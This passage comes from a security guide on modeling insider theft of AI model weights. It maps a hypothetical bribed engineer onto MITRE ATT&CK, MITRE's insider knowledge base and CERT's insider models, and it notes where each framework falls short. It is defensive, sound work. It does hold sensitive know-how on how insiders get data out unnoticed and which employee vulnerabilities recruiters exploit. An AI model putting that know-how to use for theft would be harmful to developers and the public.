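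For candidate placement, Establish Accounts covers the online profiles that support a false identity, but a placed candidate may use their real name. No technique in the table above covers passing an interview and receiving a legitimate account from the employer. Recruiting processes appear in the Social Engineering description only as one of several ordinary business workflows that can hide a malicious request.

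Trusted Relationship is useful for mapping organizational leverage. An attacker can study the company's partners, which ATT&CK covers under Gather Victim Org Information: Business Relationships (T1591.002), then enter through a partner's connection. No technique covers an investor who pressures the company to accept that partner. For organizationally approved access, ATT&CK only partly covers even the removal of data, because executives may have authorized the transfer and exempted it from monitoring.

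Ordinary social engineering, which RAND lists under compromised credentials, fits ATT&CK much better than any of these five. Its stages mostly involve messages, logins and files, so network defenders can already map many cases in which an employee is deceived.

### Paid employees in the LAPSUS$ entry

ATT&CK covers insiders to some extent, though people sometimes say it leaves them out. One example is its entry for LAPSUS$, a criminal extortion group active since at least mid-2021. Krebs on Security (2022) quotes Microsoft's account of how the group advertised for employees and contractors who would sell their access. For a fee, the accomplice handed over a password and approved the login prompt, or installed remote-control software such as AnyDesk on a work computer.

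MITRE's *LAPSUS$* (2022) lists the group's payments to employees, suppliers and business partners for credentials under Compromise Accounts: Email Accounts (T1586.002). It lists recruited employees who approve multi-factor authentication prompts or install software under User Execution (T1204), the technique for attacks that depend on a user running something.

Neither Compromise Accounts nor User Execution fits these cases well. In 2020, MITRE described Compromise Accounts as taking over an existing online identity to exploit the trust other people place in it. LAPSUS$ wanted access to the employer's systems, and the employee's reputation was irrelevant. User Execution usually involves someone fooled into opening a file, while these employees knew they were helping an outsider. Searching the technique names for bribery or recruitment finds nothing, because the bribe appears only in the notes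 on how LAPSUS$ used the techniques.

LAPSUS$ also sent some users repeated login prompts, hoping they would approve one. MITRE records this separately as Multi-Factor Authentication Request Generation (T1621). An approval from a bribed employee could look just like one from an employee who was tired of the prompts.

A purchased login gives network defenders more signs to detect than the engineer's theft. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, pointed out that purchased credentials let LAPSUS$ operate like an insider with the employee's privileges. But the person using them is still an outsider, who may connect from an unfamiliar device or address. The engineer works from her usual computer and knows which files to open. A threat model should therefore have separate rows for an employee who sells access and one who carries out the theft, even if the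 same recruiter pays both.

LAPSUS$ may be unusually well documented because it advertised openly and Microsoft published what it found. Nickels (2021), in *Getting Started with ATT&CK*, notes that the techniques listed for each group come solely from open-source reporting. If the page for a state's hacking group doesn't mention paid employees, that is only weak evidence that the state doesn't pay any.

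ATT&CK also covers Operation Dream Job, in which North Korea's Lazarus Group offered fictitious jobs to employees of defense and aerospace companies. MITRE records the group's fake LinkedIn accounts under Establish Accounts and its messages under Phishing: Spearphishing via Service. These techniques fit well because the supposed recruiter wanted the target to open a malicious file. If the same recruiter offered a consulting fee and never sent a file, the contact would look much the same, but most of the later techniques would no longer apply.

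### The same engineer in the kill chain

Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, published in 2011, is another common model of intrusions. It has seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. MITRE considers it complementary to ATT&CK, whose tactics have no fixed order and need not all occur in one intrusion.

The bribed engineer fits the kill chain less well than ATT&CK. The recruiter does reconnaissance and the theft is an action on objectives, but she needs no malware, software flaw or remote-control channel. Calling the offer "delivery" and her acceptance "exploitation" doesn't help a defender, because the usual measures for those phases, such as email filters and software patches, don't stop a bribe.

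The kill chain's main practical lesson, that stopping any one phase stops the attack, holds only if the attacker needs every phase. This engineer doesn't need the middle five, so a company could have excellent defenses against all of them and still lose its weights.

### Should a network taxonomy include recruitment?

MITRE has reasons to leave recruitment out. A private conversation produces no telemetry, and few victims publish cases of bribery. The people who could act on recruitment also tend to work in personnel security, human resources or law. An analyst who watches network alerts can't, and probably shouldn't, interview an engineer about a new consulting job.

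The telemetry argument is the weakest of these. The current Reconnaissance and Resource Development tactics already cover actions outside the victim's environment, and the old PRE-ATT&CK marked some entries as undetectable by common defenses, as CIRCL's copy shows. MITRE evidently thinks a step can be worth listing even when the victim can't observe it.

The shortage of public reports is a better reason to leave out a technique for paying insiders, but it isn't decisive either. MITRE tells contributors that it accepts only behavior observed in real operations, and the LAPSUS$ case meets that standard. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, and they allow some discretion for behavior that is probably common but underreported. There is much less evidence for some related methods, such as threatening an engineer's family to get weights,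 so MITRE could reasonably add a technique for paying insiders without adding one for every human entry.

The argument about different defenders is the strongest. MITRE asks, among other things, whether a proposed technique would be useful to ATT&CK users. A network team might gain little from a "bribe an employee" technique that it can't test or monitor. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2025 Impact Report* also lists insider threat among the center's research areas for 2026, so MITRE has another place for this work.

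ATT&CK can mislead a company that uses it to judge its overall security. Teams often color in the techniques they can detect, and executives may take a mostly colored chart to mean that most attacks are covered. But the chart has no box for bribery, so a team could detect all 227 Enterprise techniques and color in every box without any measure that addresses bribery.

Strom and colleagues warn against using ATT&CK as a checklist and say that covering every technique is unrealistic. Even a technique marked as covered may be poorly detected. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describe a case study of 144 detection rules for Windows security logs, which showed that ATT&CK mappings alone don't reveal how deep or good the coverage is. A second study, of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, showed that high technique coverage can hide weaknesses in the rules. Both studies concern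 techniques that ATT&CK lists, so better rules could fix the problem, but a route that ATT&CK omits is harder to notice.

On balance, a technique for recruiting insiders would be a sensible addition under Resource Development. It would resemble existing entries there and let analysts classify cases like LAPSUS$ more accurately. But an AI developer can't wait for MITRE to add one, and the new entry wouldn't help its network team detect bribes, so the company has to include recruitment in its own threat model either way.

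### What to write in the empty cells

When ATT&CK has no match for an action, a useful entry records that and names someone who will deal with the action anyway. A reviewer shouldn't write "not applicable", because the attack still depends on the action, or enter the nearest technique just to avoid a blank, because a colleague may later count the action as covered. For the bribe in the worked example, the entry might read as follows.

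| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Recruiter offers money for the weights, and the engineer accepts |
| ATT&CK technique | None in v20.1; Social Engineering considered and rejected because it doesn't cover payment |
| Evidence | LAPSUS$ paid employees for access; applying this to model weights is an inference |
| Who might notice | The engineer herself, or a colleague she tells |
| Measure and owner | Confidential reporting of outside offers; personnel security |
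| Next chance to notice it on the network | Bulk copy to the test machine; network security |

The last line connects the two teams. Both need to know that if personnel security misses the offer, network security has to notice the copy. For a partly mapped action, the reviewer should keep the technique and note the mismatch, for example "Valid Accounts, used by the account's owner; alerts for unfamiliar devices won't help."

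Some threat-modeling software requires an identifier in every row. *CAPEC-416*, from MITRE's separate catalog of attack patterns, can fill that field because it covers manipulating people into giving information or taking an action, with or without outright deception. It is far too broad to show that a defense works, so the row still needs an owner and a measure.

MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year, and the reviewer should recheck the unmapped and partly mapped rows after each release. Many will probably stay that way for a while, so the company needs another source for describing what insiders do in the meantime.

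## Adding insider techniques from MITRE's insider threat knowledge base

MITRE's Insider Threat TTP Knowledge Base is a public collection of tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) that insiders have used. It comes from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded nonprofit research organization that MITRE runs. The Center gathers insider cases from companies and records which ATT&CK techniques appear in them. These records help a reviewer decide which techniques to monitor first, but they add very little about how an outsider recruits or threatens an employee.

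### How the Center collects cases

The Center published the first version in February 2022. The researchers started from the Enterprise matrix and picked out techniques that appeared in real case files (CrowdStrike, 2022). CrowdStrike, a security company, supplied a significant amount of the data, including files from its own incident response teams. Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Verizon also backed the project. The researchers separated what insiders did in documented cases from what they would or could do, and graded techniques as frequent, moderate or infrequent.

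Contributors submit cases through a secure portal. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Knowledge Base*, each submission lists the insider's techniques in order, the data that revealed them and some facts about the insider. The Center's researchers validate the submissions and use green on a chart of ATT&CK to mark the techniques that insiders used in the contributed cases.

Version 1 of the knowledge base had 31 techniques and 20 sub-techniques. Version 2, released in March 2024, has 47 techniques, 29 sub-techniques and 36 mitigations (ways to prevent a technique from working), according to *More Threat Informed in More Ways With More Defenders* (Sundar, 2024). These totals seem to include repeats, because ATT&CK lists some techniques under more than one tactic. Valid Accounts, for example, appears three times in the table in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Identifying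 and Mitigating Threats*. Counting each entry once gives 43 techniques and 27 sub-techniques, so the knowledge base has about a fifth as many techniques as the current Enterprise matrix.

Version 2 appears to be the latest release as of late 2026. Its tactic labels therefore predate MITRE's split of Defense Evasion in April, and a team that imports the data has to update the labels.

Every technique in the knowledge base is also in ATT&CK, so it can't supply a technique for a threat model row that has no match in ATT&CK. It adds evidence that insiders, as well as outside hackers, have used particular techniques. The mitigations need more caution because MITRE had validated them against external attackers, and the Center's researchers were still checking how well they apply to insiders.

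### What insiders most often do

CrowdStrike lists six patterns from the first version of the knowledge base. Insiders routinely use simple methods, rely on privileges they already have, and gather data in one place before taking it out ("staging" in ATT&CK). They commonly remove data on portable drives, by email or through cloud storage, and they also steal data the company stores in the cloud. Few of these actions require special skill or tools, and most also occur in ordinary office work.

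The frequencies partly reflect where companies look. CrowdStrike also reports the Center's observation that security teams detect only what they train analysts to find. Many companies already monitor portable drives, email and cloud storage, so thefts through these channels are more likely to become cases than thefts through unmonitored channels, which may never reach the Center.

The order would probably also change for model weights. Email is useless for sending terabytes, although it can carry a password or an encryption key. A few portable drives or a cloud account can hold a full set of weights, so they deserve more attention.

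The knowledge base covers the bribed engineer logging in with her own account, copying the weights to a test machine, compressing them and uploading them to cloud storage. It omits splitting the files into pieces (T1030), perhaps because few thefts in the contributed cases involved so much data. It also omits the consultant's first message, the months of payments and the final offer.

A few entries do fall under Reconnaissance and Resource Development, the two ATT&CK tactics for preparation. Acquire Access (T1650) comes closest to a bribe. It covers buying existing access to a system, usually from criminals who broke in earlier. It could describe an outsider who buys an employee's login, but it fits the engineer poorly because she keeps her access and commits the theft herself. The Center's table lists no data source that would reveal such a purchase.

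The case records have the same limitation. They include fields for log types, timestamps and the insider's job, but none for a recruiter, a motive or a threat. A contributor could mention a recruiter in the case summary or notes, but some contributors leave these blank, so nobody can use them to count recruited employees reliably. In the four-stage mapping, the knowledge base therefore supports the rows for the insider's act on a system and the removal of data, but the rows for contact, persuasion and threats need other sources.

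### Observable human indicators

Version 2 also introduced observable human indicators. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Definitions* page defines one as an "objective or quantifiable fact about a person, their job or their role." The definition excludes beliefs, feelings, opinions and anything related to race, color, national origin, religion, sex, age or disability.

CrowdStrike lists nine of them. Five record whether the employee has elevated privileges, is under monitoring, works remotely, is on a performance improvement plan or holds a government security clearance. The other four are the employee's time at the company, their management level, their seniority and the turnover rate in their role.

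Personnel and IT records usually contain these facts already, so different companies can report them consistently and an investigator doesn't have to guess how loyal someone felt. Excluding national origin also makes it harder to treat all engineers from one country as suspects. That is fairer and probably better for security, because employees who expect suspicion have a reason not to report it when a stranger approaches them.

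But the rule also excludes much of what a recruiter looks for, such as opinions and feelings. Ana Montes's recruiters used her opposition to US policy, and a coerced employee may act out of fear. MITRE (2026) lists research on measuring "psychological financial strain" because debt alone doesn't capture how worried a person is. The Center's rule would allow a company to record the debt but not the worry, even though the worry may matter more to someone offering a bribe.

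The rule doesn't explain every omission. An undeclared consulting contract and an employee's report of an unusual job offer are both objective facts, but neither is among the nine. An AI developer could still record both in its own cases without breaking the rule.

The Center hopes the indicators will show which types of people are more likely to become insider threats. Case data alone can't show this, because it covers only people who caused an incident. Suppose 60 percent of them had elevated privileges. If 60 percent of the workforce also has elevated privileges, then having them doesn't help predict who will become a threat. If only 15 percent of the workforce does, offenders are four times as likely as employees overall to have them. Even then, the difference may exist because privileged employees have more opportunity to steal, not because they are more likely to want to.

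MITRE's behavioral scientists, who work separately from the Center, call a pattern found among known offenders a "characteristic." They call it an "indicator" only after comparing it with the wider population and finding a meaningful difference. By that standard, the Center's observable human indicators are still characteristics. They are useful for describing past cases, but a company shouldn't add them up to score its employees.

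### Should a company plan for the likely insider or the possible one?

Jon Baker, the Center's director of research and development when the project launched, argued that insider-threat programs and security teams lose focus when they try to defend against every possible threat. He also warned against designing a program around the latest case in the news. On this view, a company should start with documented insider behavior. An employee who steals is more likely to be starting a business, selling data or helping their next employer than working for a foreign state.

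In Carnegie Mellon's collection of insider cases, outsiders had recruited or induced only 14 percent of the malicious insiders. MITRE's insider threat researchers think some programs have focused too much on counterintelligence, since insider cases often have no foreign connection. They also want programs to base detection on dozens to hundreds of cases analyzed together rather than on single case studies. A company with a small security budget would do well to follow this advice, because simple thefts by employees are common and many of the measures against them are cheap.

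For model weights, however, a lack of state operations in company data is weak evidence that none took place. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes its *Insider Threat TTP Knowledge Base* (2024) as covering "detected and documented" actions. A case is included only if someone notices the theft, the company investigates, and its managers agree to share the result. A state that spends a year recruiting an engineer will try hard to keep the theft from being noticed. If the company does find out, its lawyers or the government may want to keep the case secret.

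If each state operation against a contributing company had a 5 percent chance of ending up in the collection, there would be about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of ten such operations appeared in it. The 5 percent is invented, but the true figure could easily be lower. The collection may also already include state cases that no one can identify, because the records have no field for who was behind the theft.

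The size of the loss matters too. A 1 percent yearly chance of losing something worth $500 million has the same expected cost as a certain yearly loss of $5 million, but ranking by frequency alone would put the smaller loss far ahead.

People who steal weights may also differ from people who steal other company data. A departing salesperson can use a customer list at once, but weights are worth much less to someone without the expensive hardware needed to run a leading model, and a rival company that used them openly could face serious legal trouble. States and well-funded groups therefore probably make up a larger share of those who want weights than of those behind insider theft generally, though no contributed data can confirm this yet.

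The argument for preparing for rare attacks can go too far, since it could justify any expense to prevent a catastrophic attack that leaves no evidence. A reasonable test is to require evidence of similar attacks in other settings. Recruitment by intelligence services meets this test because governments have documented many cases, though few are known to involve AI developers.

The two positions conflict least over network monitoring. A recruited engineer and a self-motivated one may copy the same files to the same test machine, so the knowledge base is a sensible guide to which techniques to monitor first, though a poor one to which attackers belong in the threat model. RAND's list is better for that. The knowledge base's technique frequencies are also less reliable for a recruited employee, because a professional recruiter can coach her to avoid the usual channels.

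### MITRE's separate Insider Threat Framework Initiative

MITRE's insider researchers disagree with the Center about frameworks as well as priorities. They are developing their own framework, and MITRE states on the project's page that frameworks for external attackers "do not work for insider threat" because insiders exploit the organization's own procedures, hide malicious actions within their normal work, and do things that involve no computer and break no rule. The researchers therefore want their framework to include physical, organizational and human components as well as computer activity.

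These additions would matter in the case of the bribed engineer. She might take several steps that the knowledge base wouldn't include, most of them before she copies anything.

| Hypothetical action | Component | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| She asks to join the team that manages backup copies of the weights | Organizational | Her manager |
| She asks a colleague which transfers need approval | Human | The colleague |
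| She invents an urgent customer test to get an exception to the transfer limits | Organizational | Whoever approves exceptions, if they check with the customer |
| She walks out of the building with a drive | Physical | Security guards |

ATT&CK covers copying data onto the drive. But a reviewer who adds rows only for actions with an ATT&CK identifier would miss the other actions, and detecting those could give the company an earlier chance to stop the theft.

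MITRE's claim still seems too strong for the later stages. ATT&CK describes the engineer's copying, compression and upload accurately enough for a network team to know which logs to collect. The team can't use it to determine whether she had a good reason for these actions, but MITRE had much the same difficulty in its own experiments.

The new framework isn't available for comparison. MITRE's 2026 summary of its insider work still lists it under "Coming Soon," and MITRE plans to share it only with vetted insider-threat leaders who need it. Some organizations have contributed five closed cases and others hundreds, but MITRE doesn't give a total. The framework may have some of the same selection bias as the Center's knowledge base, because it too depends on cases that organizations have discovered and agreed to share. Government contributors could reduce that bias if they submit espionage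 cases.

MITRE has published some results from related experiments with real employees on live corporate networks. MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) covers 150 office-based employees in 2018 and 150 remote ones in 2021, who searched for and collected sensitive information. The researchers analyzed 8,626 different computer activities from the two studies combined and found that malicious participants searched for and collected information differently from employees who did the same task as part of their jobs. Most of the resulting indicators worked for both office and remote staff, but most also required monitoring software on the employee's computer rather than on the network.

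The researchers also tested whether the order of activities helps to identify a malicious employee. Only 13 of nearly six million sequences looked potentially useful, and with so many candidates, a few could look useful by chance. MITRE therefore recommends looking for combinations of risky activities, regardless of order. It also advises against treating work outside normal hours as a warning sign unless it is extreme, so the engineer's evening login should be given little weight.

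Through interviews and questionnaires, the researchers collected 24 techniques for removing data and 76 for avoiding detection or blame. Many broke no rules, and malicious removals were hard to tell from legitimate ones even when they appeared in logs. The researchers concluded that insider threat programs should focus on risky activity before data leaves, because detecting removal alone is unlikely to be worth the cost.

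That conclusion applies less well to weights. Employees send documents to customers and partners all the time, but few have any reason to send terabytes of weights outside the company. Such a transfer stands out more, and the company can ask for an explanation before the transfer finishes. AI developers should follow MITRE's advice to monitor searching and collection, but they should also keep monitoring large transfers.

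MITRE hasn't made the detailed list of 100 techniques public, but the head of a company's insider-risk program can request it for free. MITRE's 2026 summary offers methods for getting employees to report foreign recruitment and malicious elicitation. These would help with the contact stage, which the Center's knowledge base leaves out.

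## Using the CERT models to describe how employees come to steal

MITRE's knowledge base records what insiders do on computers but not what led them to do it. The best-known research on that question comes from the CERT Division, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that has studied insiders since 2001. Its models describe the months before a theft, when a network team would see little or nothing.

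### CERT's case collection and diagrams

CERT had collected over 3,000 insider incidents by 2021, according to the seventh edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), which appears to be the latest edition as of late 2026. CERT includes an incident only if a court convicted the insider or found them liable. The collection leans toward banks and government. Of the victims with a recorded industry, 28 percent were in finance and insurance, and only 6.5 percent were in information technology.

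*A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) divides CERT's cases into four types: fraud, sabotage of computer systems, theft of intellectual property, and national security espionage. The 2021 guide also covers misuse of authorized access, unintentional incidents and workplace violence. These types describe the crime rather than the person who committed it. An engineer who sells weights to a rival company has stolen intellectual property, but the same act looks more like espionage if the buyer works for a foreign government. She may not know whom the buyer works for.

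CERT models each type of insider crime separately. According to a book extract published by InformIT, CERT's researchers found one distinct pattern in almost every sabotage case but needed two overlapping models to describe theft of intellectual property.

The models are system-dynamics diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow means either that the effect rises and falls with the cause or that it moves the opposite way. Arrows that lead back to their starting point form a loop. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, as when people with flu infect others, and a balancing loop counteracts it, as a thermostat does. *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) gives the rule that a loop is balancing if it has an odd number of opposite-direction arrows, and reinforcing otherwise. For example, more theft creates more chances of detection,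 which make the thief more afraid, which reduces theft. Only the last arrow is opposite-direction, so this loop is balancing.

### The entitled independent

Moore and colleagues studied 48 thefts of intellectual property that took place and were prosecuted in the United States and left enough records to analyze. In 27 of them, the thief acted mainly alone and wanted the material for a new job or a side business. CERT calls this kind of thief the entitled independent.

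The model starts with an employee who wants to contribute. As he works on a product, he comes to feel that it is partly his, and each further contribution strengthens that feeling. (CERT uses "he," and 92 percent of the thieves were men.) Praise can also strengthen his sense of ownership. One of the researchers met an employee who was at significant risk of becoming an insider threat and whose company had told him that his work saved it "millions of dollars."

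Then the company disappoints him, typically by refusing a raise, a promotion or a transfer. He becomes less loyal and looks for another job. Once he has an offer, he wants to take the material with him. Fear of getting caught should hold him back, but he can reduce it by lying to hide what he is doing, which creates a reinforcing loop.

Only 22 percent of the 27 employees explicitly deceived their employer, perhaps because most didn't think they were doing anything wrong. More than a third took the material in case they ever needed it.

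### The ambitious leader

The other 21 cases involved a leader, inside or outside the company, who drew insiders into a larger plan. The head of one securities firm's public finance department had his staff collect documents for a competitor, then handed in everyone's resignations over a weekend. In about half of these cases, the insider planned to build a competing product or lure away clients, and in most of the rest, the insider was helping a new employer.

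This model begins nearly the same way as the first, except that a promise of greater rewards replaces dissatisfaction, and the plan then grows. In 52 percent of these cases, the lead insider had access to only part of the material and had to get the rest, usually by recruiting colleagues. One lead insider asked her supervisor to put her on a special project with highly sensitive information weeks before she left the country with a company laptop. If a company divides access to its weights among several people, a thief has to recruit more colleagues or seek more access, which gives others more chances to notice.

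The longer an insider works on the plan, the harder it becomes to back out. Moore and colleagues attribute this to the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of the effort already put into it, though they can't confirm that it operated in these cases. They describe a job hunter who met a man online and believed his false claim that he owned a competing business. She was reluctant to send him anything confidential at first, but she sent more and more as the friendship grew and he kept asking. By then he could also have blackmailed her. This part of CERT's work comes closest to the case of the engineer with the consulting contract.

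| Share of cases in which the insider | Entitled independent (27) | Ambitious leader (21) | All (48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed signs of job dissatisfaction | 33% | 10% | 23% |
| Disregarded an intellectual-property agreement | 41% | 48% | 44% |
| Planned the theft more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% | 50% |
| Stole within their own area of work | 74% | 86% | 79% |
| Had helped develop what they stole | 37% | 62% | 48% |
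| Began stealing more than a month before leaving | 19% | 43% | 29% |
| Stole within a month of resignation | 52% | 62% | 56% |
| Explicitly deceived the employer | 22% | 43% | 31% |

These numbers are small. Only two ambitious-leader cases make up the 10 percent with signs of dissatisfaction. Moore and colleagues warn that nobody can generalize from their sample with any confidence.

They also write that entitled independents are more likely than ambitious leaders to steal within their own area and to have helped develop the material, but their table shows the opposite on both counts. Fewer than half of all the thieves had helped develop what they took. Feeling entitled is a plausible motive, and a few thieves expressed it strongly, but the evidence that it is the main cause is weaker than the model's name suggests.

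### The month around resignation

CERT found that 56 percent of these thieves stole within a month of resignation, compared with 9 percent of offenders across all the crimes in its collection. The final month is only about 2 percent of a four-year job, so the thefts are strikingly concentrated around resignation even if the exact figure is uncertain. An obvious explanation is that 65 percent of the thieves had already accepted another job or started a competing company.

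A company can act on this cheaply. *Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013) recommends keeping at least a month of file-access and building-access logs for every employee, so that the company can review them when someone resigns.

For model weights, that review may come too late. A manufacturer that finds in its logs that a design was taken can still sue the new employer before the product reaches the market. But if an engineer uploaded model weights two weeks before she resigned, finding the upload in the logs won't let the company recall the copy. Reviewing logs after a resignation is still worthwhile, but the company also needs alerts that work before anyone knows she is leaving.

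The boundaries of the window are unclear too. Moore and colleagues use "resignation" and "departure" almost interchangeably, although a notice period can separate them by weeks. Collins and colleagues count 30 days on either side of leaving. To cover the whole window, a company should start looking before the employee resigns and keep checking for access after the last day.

### Thefts that benefit foreign organizations

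Collins and colleagues looked at 29 cases in which insiders used computers to steal intellectual property from American organizations for a foreign company or government. They left out thefts of classified and export-controlled information, so the sample misses much of what intelligence services want most. More than 70 percent of these insiders were scientists or engineers, compared with 21 percent of those who stole for a domestic organization. On average, thefts for foreign organizations cost the victims four times as much as thefts for domestic ones.

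A foreign organization clearly made the first contact and provided money or technical help in only six cases. In 12 others, a foreign organization knew about the theft in some way, but nobody could tell who had approached whom. The remaining 11 insiders started out self-motivated and offered the material themselves, so a company that watched only for foreign recruiters would have missed them.

In 2011, all 12 cases of theft for foreign organizations fitted the ambitious-leader model. In the larger sample, about a third of the 29 such cases fitted the entitled-independent model instead.

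In 22 of the 29 cases, the beneficiary was in the insider's country of birth. Screening staff by country of birth would still be a mistake. The sample contains only thefts that helped someone abroad, and that selection makes a link to the insider's country of birth likely. At an AI developer with an international staff, nearly everyone such screening flagged would be innocent.

Nobody in the sample is known to have used malicious code or a software flaw. In 17 of the 21 cases with information about computer access, the insider had an authorized account, though six of those accounts didn't include permission to view the stolen material. In the other four, the insider had no computer access and got in by bribing colleagues, stealing their credentials or tricking them.

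One case resembles the hypothetical engineer's recruitment quite closely. An outside party invited a senior research engineer to lecture in his country of birth, and during the trip a foreign company offered him consulting work. Over more than five years, the company paid him over $150,000 for trade secrets worth an estimated $45 million or more. He had the payments sent to relatives. His employer found out only because it happened to interview someone who had worked for the foreign company.

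### Comparing saboteurs with spies

Band and colleagues wanted to know whether companies could use the same measures against sabotage and espionage. They compared 30 cases of computer sabotage with nine espionage cases that involved the use of computers. The US Defense Department's personnel security research center, which sponsored the project, chose the espionage cases. The team built a model of each crime, then a third model of what the two had in common.

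In both groups, most offenders had personal problems that predated the crime, such as a history of breaking rules, and stressful events made things worse. Their behavior often worried people beforehand, and many took actions on computers that could have alerted the organization. Organizations often overlooked rule violations, and weak access controls made the crimes easier.

In one loop in the common model, an employee breaks a rule and receives a sanction, which adds to the employee's stress and resentment and leads to worse behavior. A company that punishes small violations clumsily risks this loop. Another loop involves rewards. Robert Hanssen, the FBI spy, needed money for his debts, but the payments led him to spend more, so he needed still more money. A company risks this second loop if it ignores small violations.

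Espionage and sabotage differed most in the role of outsiders. Some spies had close financial and personal relationships with their handlers, while only one sabotage case involved active help from an outsider. The espionage model is therefore more relevant to a recruited engineer, but it is based on only nine cases.

Band and colleagues go too far when they call sabotage and espionage variations on the same behavior. Elsewhere in the report, they caution that the crimes are not identical and do not involve similar types of people. They had no comparison group of honest employees with similar problems. They also had to infer some causes because the records were incomplete, and they had information about personal predispositions for only 60 percent of the sabotage cases. They call their models descriptive rather than predictive, and the models should be used that way.

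### The critical path

Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist who worked on both CERT models, also helped develop a broader account of how people become insiders. Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, describe four elements that tend to accumulate in roughly this order:

1. *Predispositions*, such as a psychiatric condition, poor social skills, earlier rule violations or contact with an adversary.
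2. *Stressors*, which can be personal, professional or financial.
3. *Concerning behavior* that colleagues or managers could notice, such as security violations or unreported foreign travel.
4. *Problematic organizational responses*, which include ignoring the behavior and reacting so harshly that the employee wants revenge.

Very few employees show all four. A good response can take someone off the path, but a bad one can have effects for years. One company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages, and security staff humiliated him as he was removed. Several years later he hacked the company and gave that treatment as his reason.

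Shaw and Sellers support the sequence with studies of known offenders. Of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had difficulties with alcohol. They also cite a finding that 92 percent of insiders who gave secrets to a foreign government had first been through at least one negative event at work, such as a poor review or a conflict with a colleague, though many honest employees have had poor reviews too.

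They also state flatly that normal, well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts. That is hard to reconcile with coercion, since a threat to someone's children might work on almost anybody. Their intended readers include intelligence officers who recruit people inside foreign institutions. A recruiter can search for the same debts and grievances that a security team worries about.

Shaw's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* (2024) describes two tools that score people against the path. One takes about two hours per person and the other about 20 minutes. Their scores correlate closely, but both tools are versions of the same model, so the correlation doesn't show that either predicts theft. Shaw calls the path a useful heuristic and says that he and his colleagues never considered it the definitive approach.

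Whitty, Ruddy and colleagues (2024), in *The prince of insiders*, tested the idea of a single path against court documents from 86 cases, nearly all American. They recorded what each insider did and calculated which actions followed one another more often than chance would predict. They found several connected pathways, some of which returned to earlier actions. For example, overseas travel followed an approach to a competitor four times and preceded one five times. These counts are too low to establish what usually happens, but they suggest that a team shouldn't wait for events to happen in a fixed order. The sample is also rather mixed, as the case they summarize concerns a medical worker who stole personal data for bank fraud.

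Whitty and colleagues argue that these thieves may come across as charming star employees rather than disgruntled ones. They asked GPT-4 to rate quotations from 29 of the insiders for Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others strategically. The average was 3.82, compared with 3.35 for the general population. This is weak evidence, because court documents tend to quote people at their most incriminating, and the population figure didn't come from rating quotations. But CERT's own cases include senior engineers and managers, which independently supports the broader point that a thief may be a valued employee.

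### Which of the five kinds of person the models fit

| Person | Closest model | What the model explains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-motivated insider | Entitled independent | Sense of ownership, a job offer, theft near departure | Theft for a cause, such as making the weights public |
| Recruited employee | Ambitious leader | Growing commitment, planning, efforts to get more access | How the recruiter found and chose her |
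| Coerced employee | Critical path, weakly | Sudden stress | She needs no grievance, ambition or earlier problem |
| Placed candidate | Ambitious leader, weakly | Planning, efforts to get more access | She was never loyal to the company |
| Deceived employee | None | Nothing, since the theft models cover only intentional acts | The whole deception |

The models work best for the self-motivated insider because most of their cases concern people who wanted to get ahead in business. They fit recruited employees only partly. An outsider had actively recruited the insider in just 25 percent of the 48 thefts, and the recruiter was often a competitor rather than an intelligence service.

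Moore and colleagues also treat a wish to help a foreign country as "implicit recruitment," even if nobody recruited the insider. A threat model should separate such insiders from those who were recruited, because a company might detect a recruiter's messages or payments. If an engineer decides on her own to help a foreign laboratory, there are none to detect until she contacts it.

The first arrow in the entitled-independent model assumes that the employee joined because she wanted to contribute, which is wrong for a placed candidate. She doesn't need a disappointment to turn her against the company, and she may avoid anything that would worry a manager. A coerced employee could have been content and loyal until the threat. Filling in the missing stages for either of them would mean inventing a motive they don't need.

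### Assumptions that fail at an AI developer

Only 23 percent of the thieves in CERT's own data showed signs of dissatisfaction, which is weak support for the idea that disgruntlement comes first. Some resentment surely went unrecorded, but an AI engineer who enjoys her job and is well paid might still sell information because a consultant flatters her, or release the weights because she believes everyone should have them. A security team that treats a grievance as a precondition for theft would overlook her.

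Departure is an even less reliable sign of theft when the employee has been recruited. Her employer will probably train a better model within a year, and the recruiter loses access to it if she resigns. The research engineer who sold secrets for more than five years was worth more to his buyers while he kept his job. The resignation window should therefore go in the row for self-motivated insiders, with a note that it offers little protection against an employee whose recruiter wants her to stay.

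The thieves in CERT's cases mostly took material from their own area of work, and none used a system or database administrator's privileged access to do it. At an AI developer, the people who can copy the weights may include administrators who had no part in training the model and feel no ownership of it. The company should start its threat model with the list of accounts that can read the weights, whether or not the account holders helped create the model.

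Finally, many of CERT's cases came to light because someone used what they had stolen. One man showed a slightly altered version of his former employer's software at a trade show, where his old colleagues recognized it. In another case, a foreign competitor's technology improved suspiciously fast. A state can run stolen weights in its own data center without selling them or showing them publicly, so the developer could remain unaware of the theft.

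## Recognizing false recruiters and consultants who approach AI engineers

The CERT models start with an employee's ambition or disappointment and leave out how a recruiter finds that employee and wins them over. Intelligence services train officers to do this, so they have written about it. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013) describes the method in the CIA's journal. In intelligence work, an officer works for the service, and an agent is the person the officer persuades to spy.

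### The recruitment cycle from the target's side

Burkett divides recruitment into six stages. The table's last column applies them to the hypothetical engineer who can read the weights and hears from a consultant.

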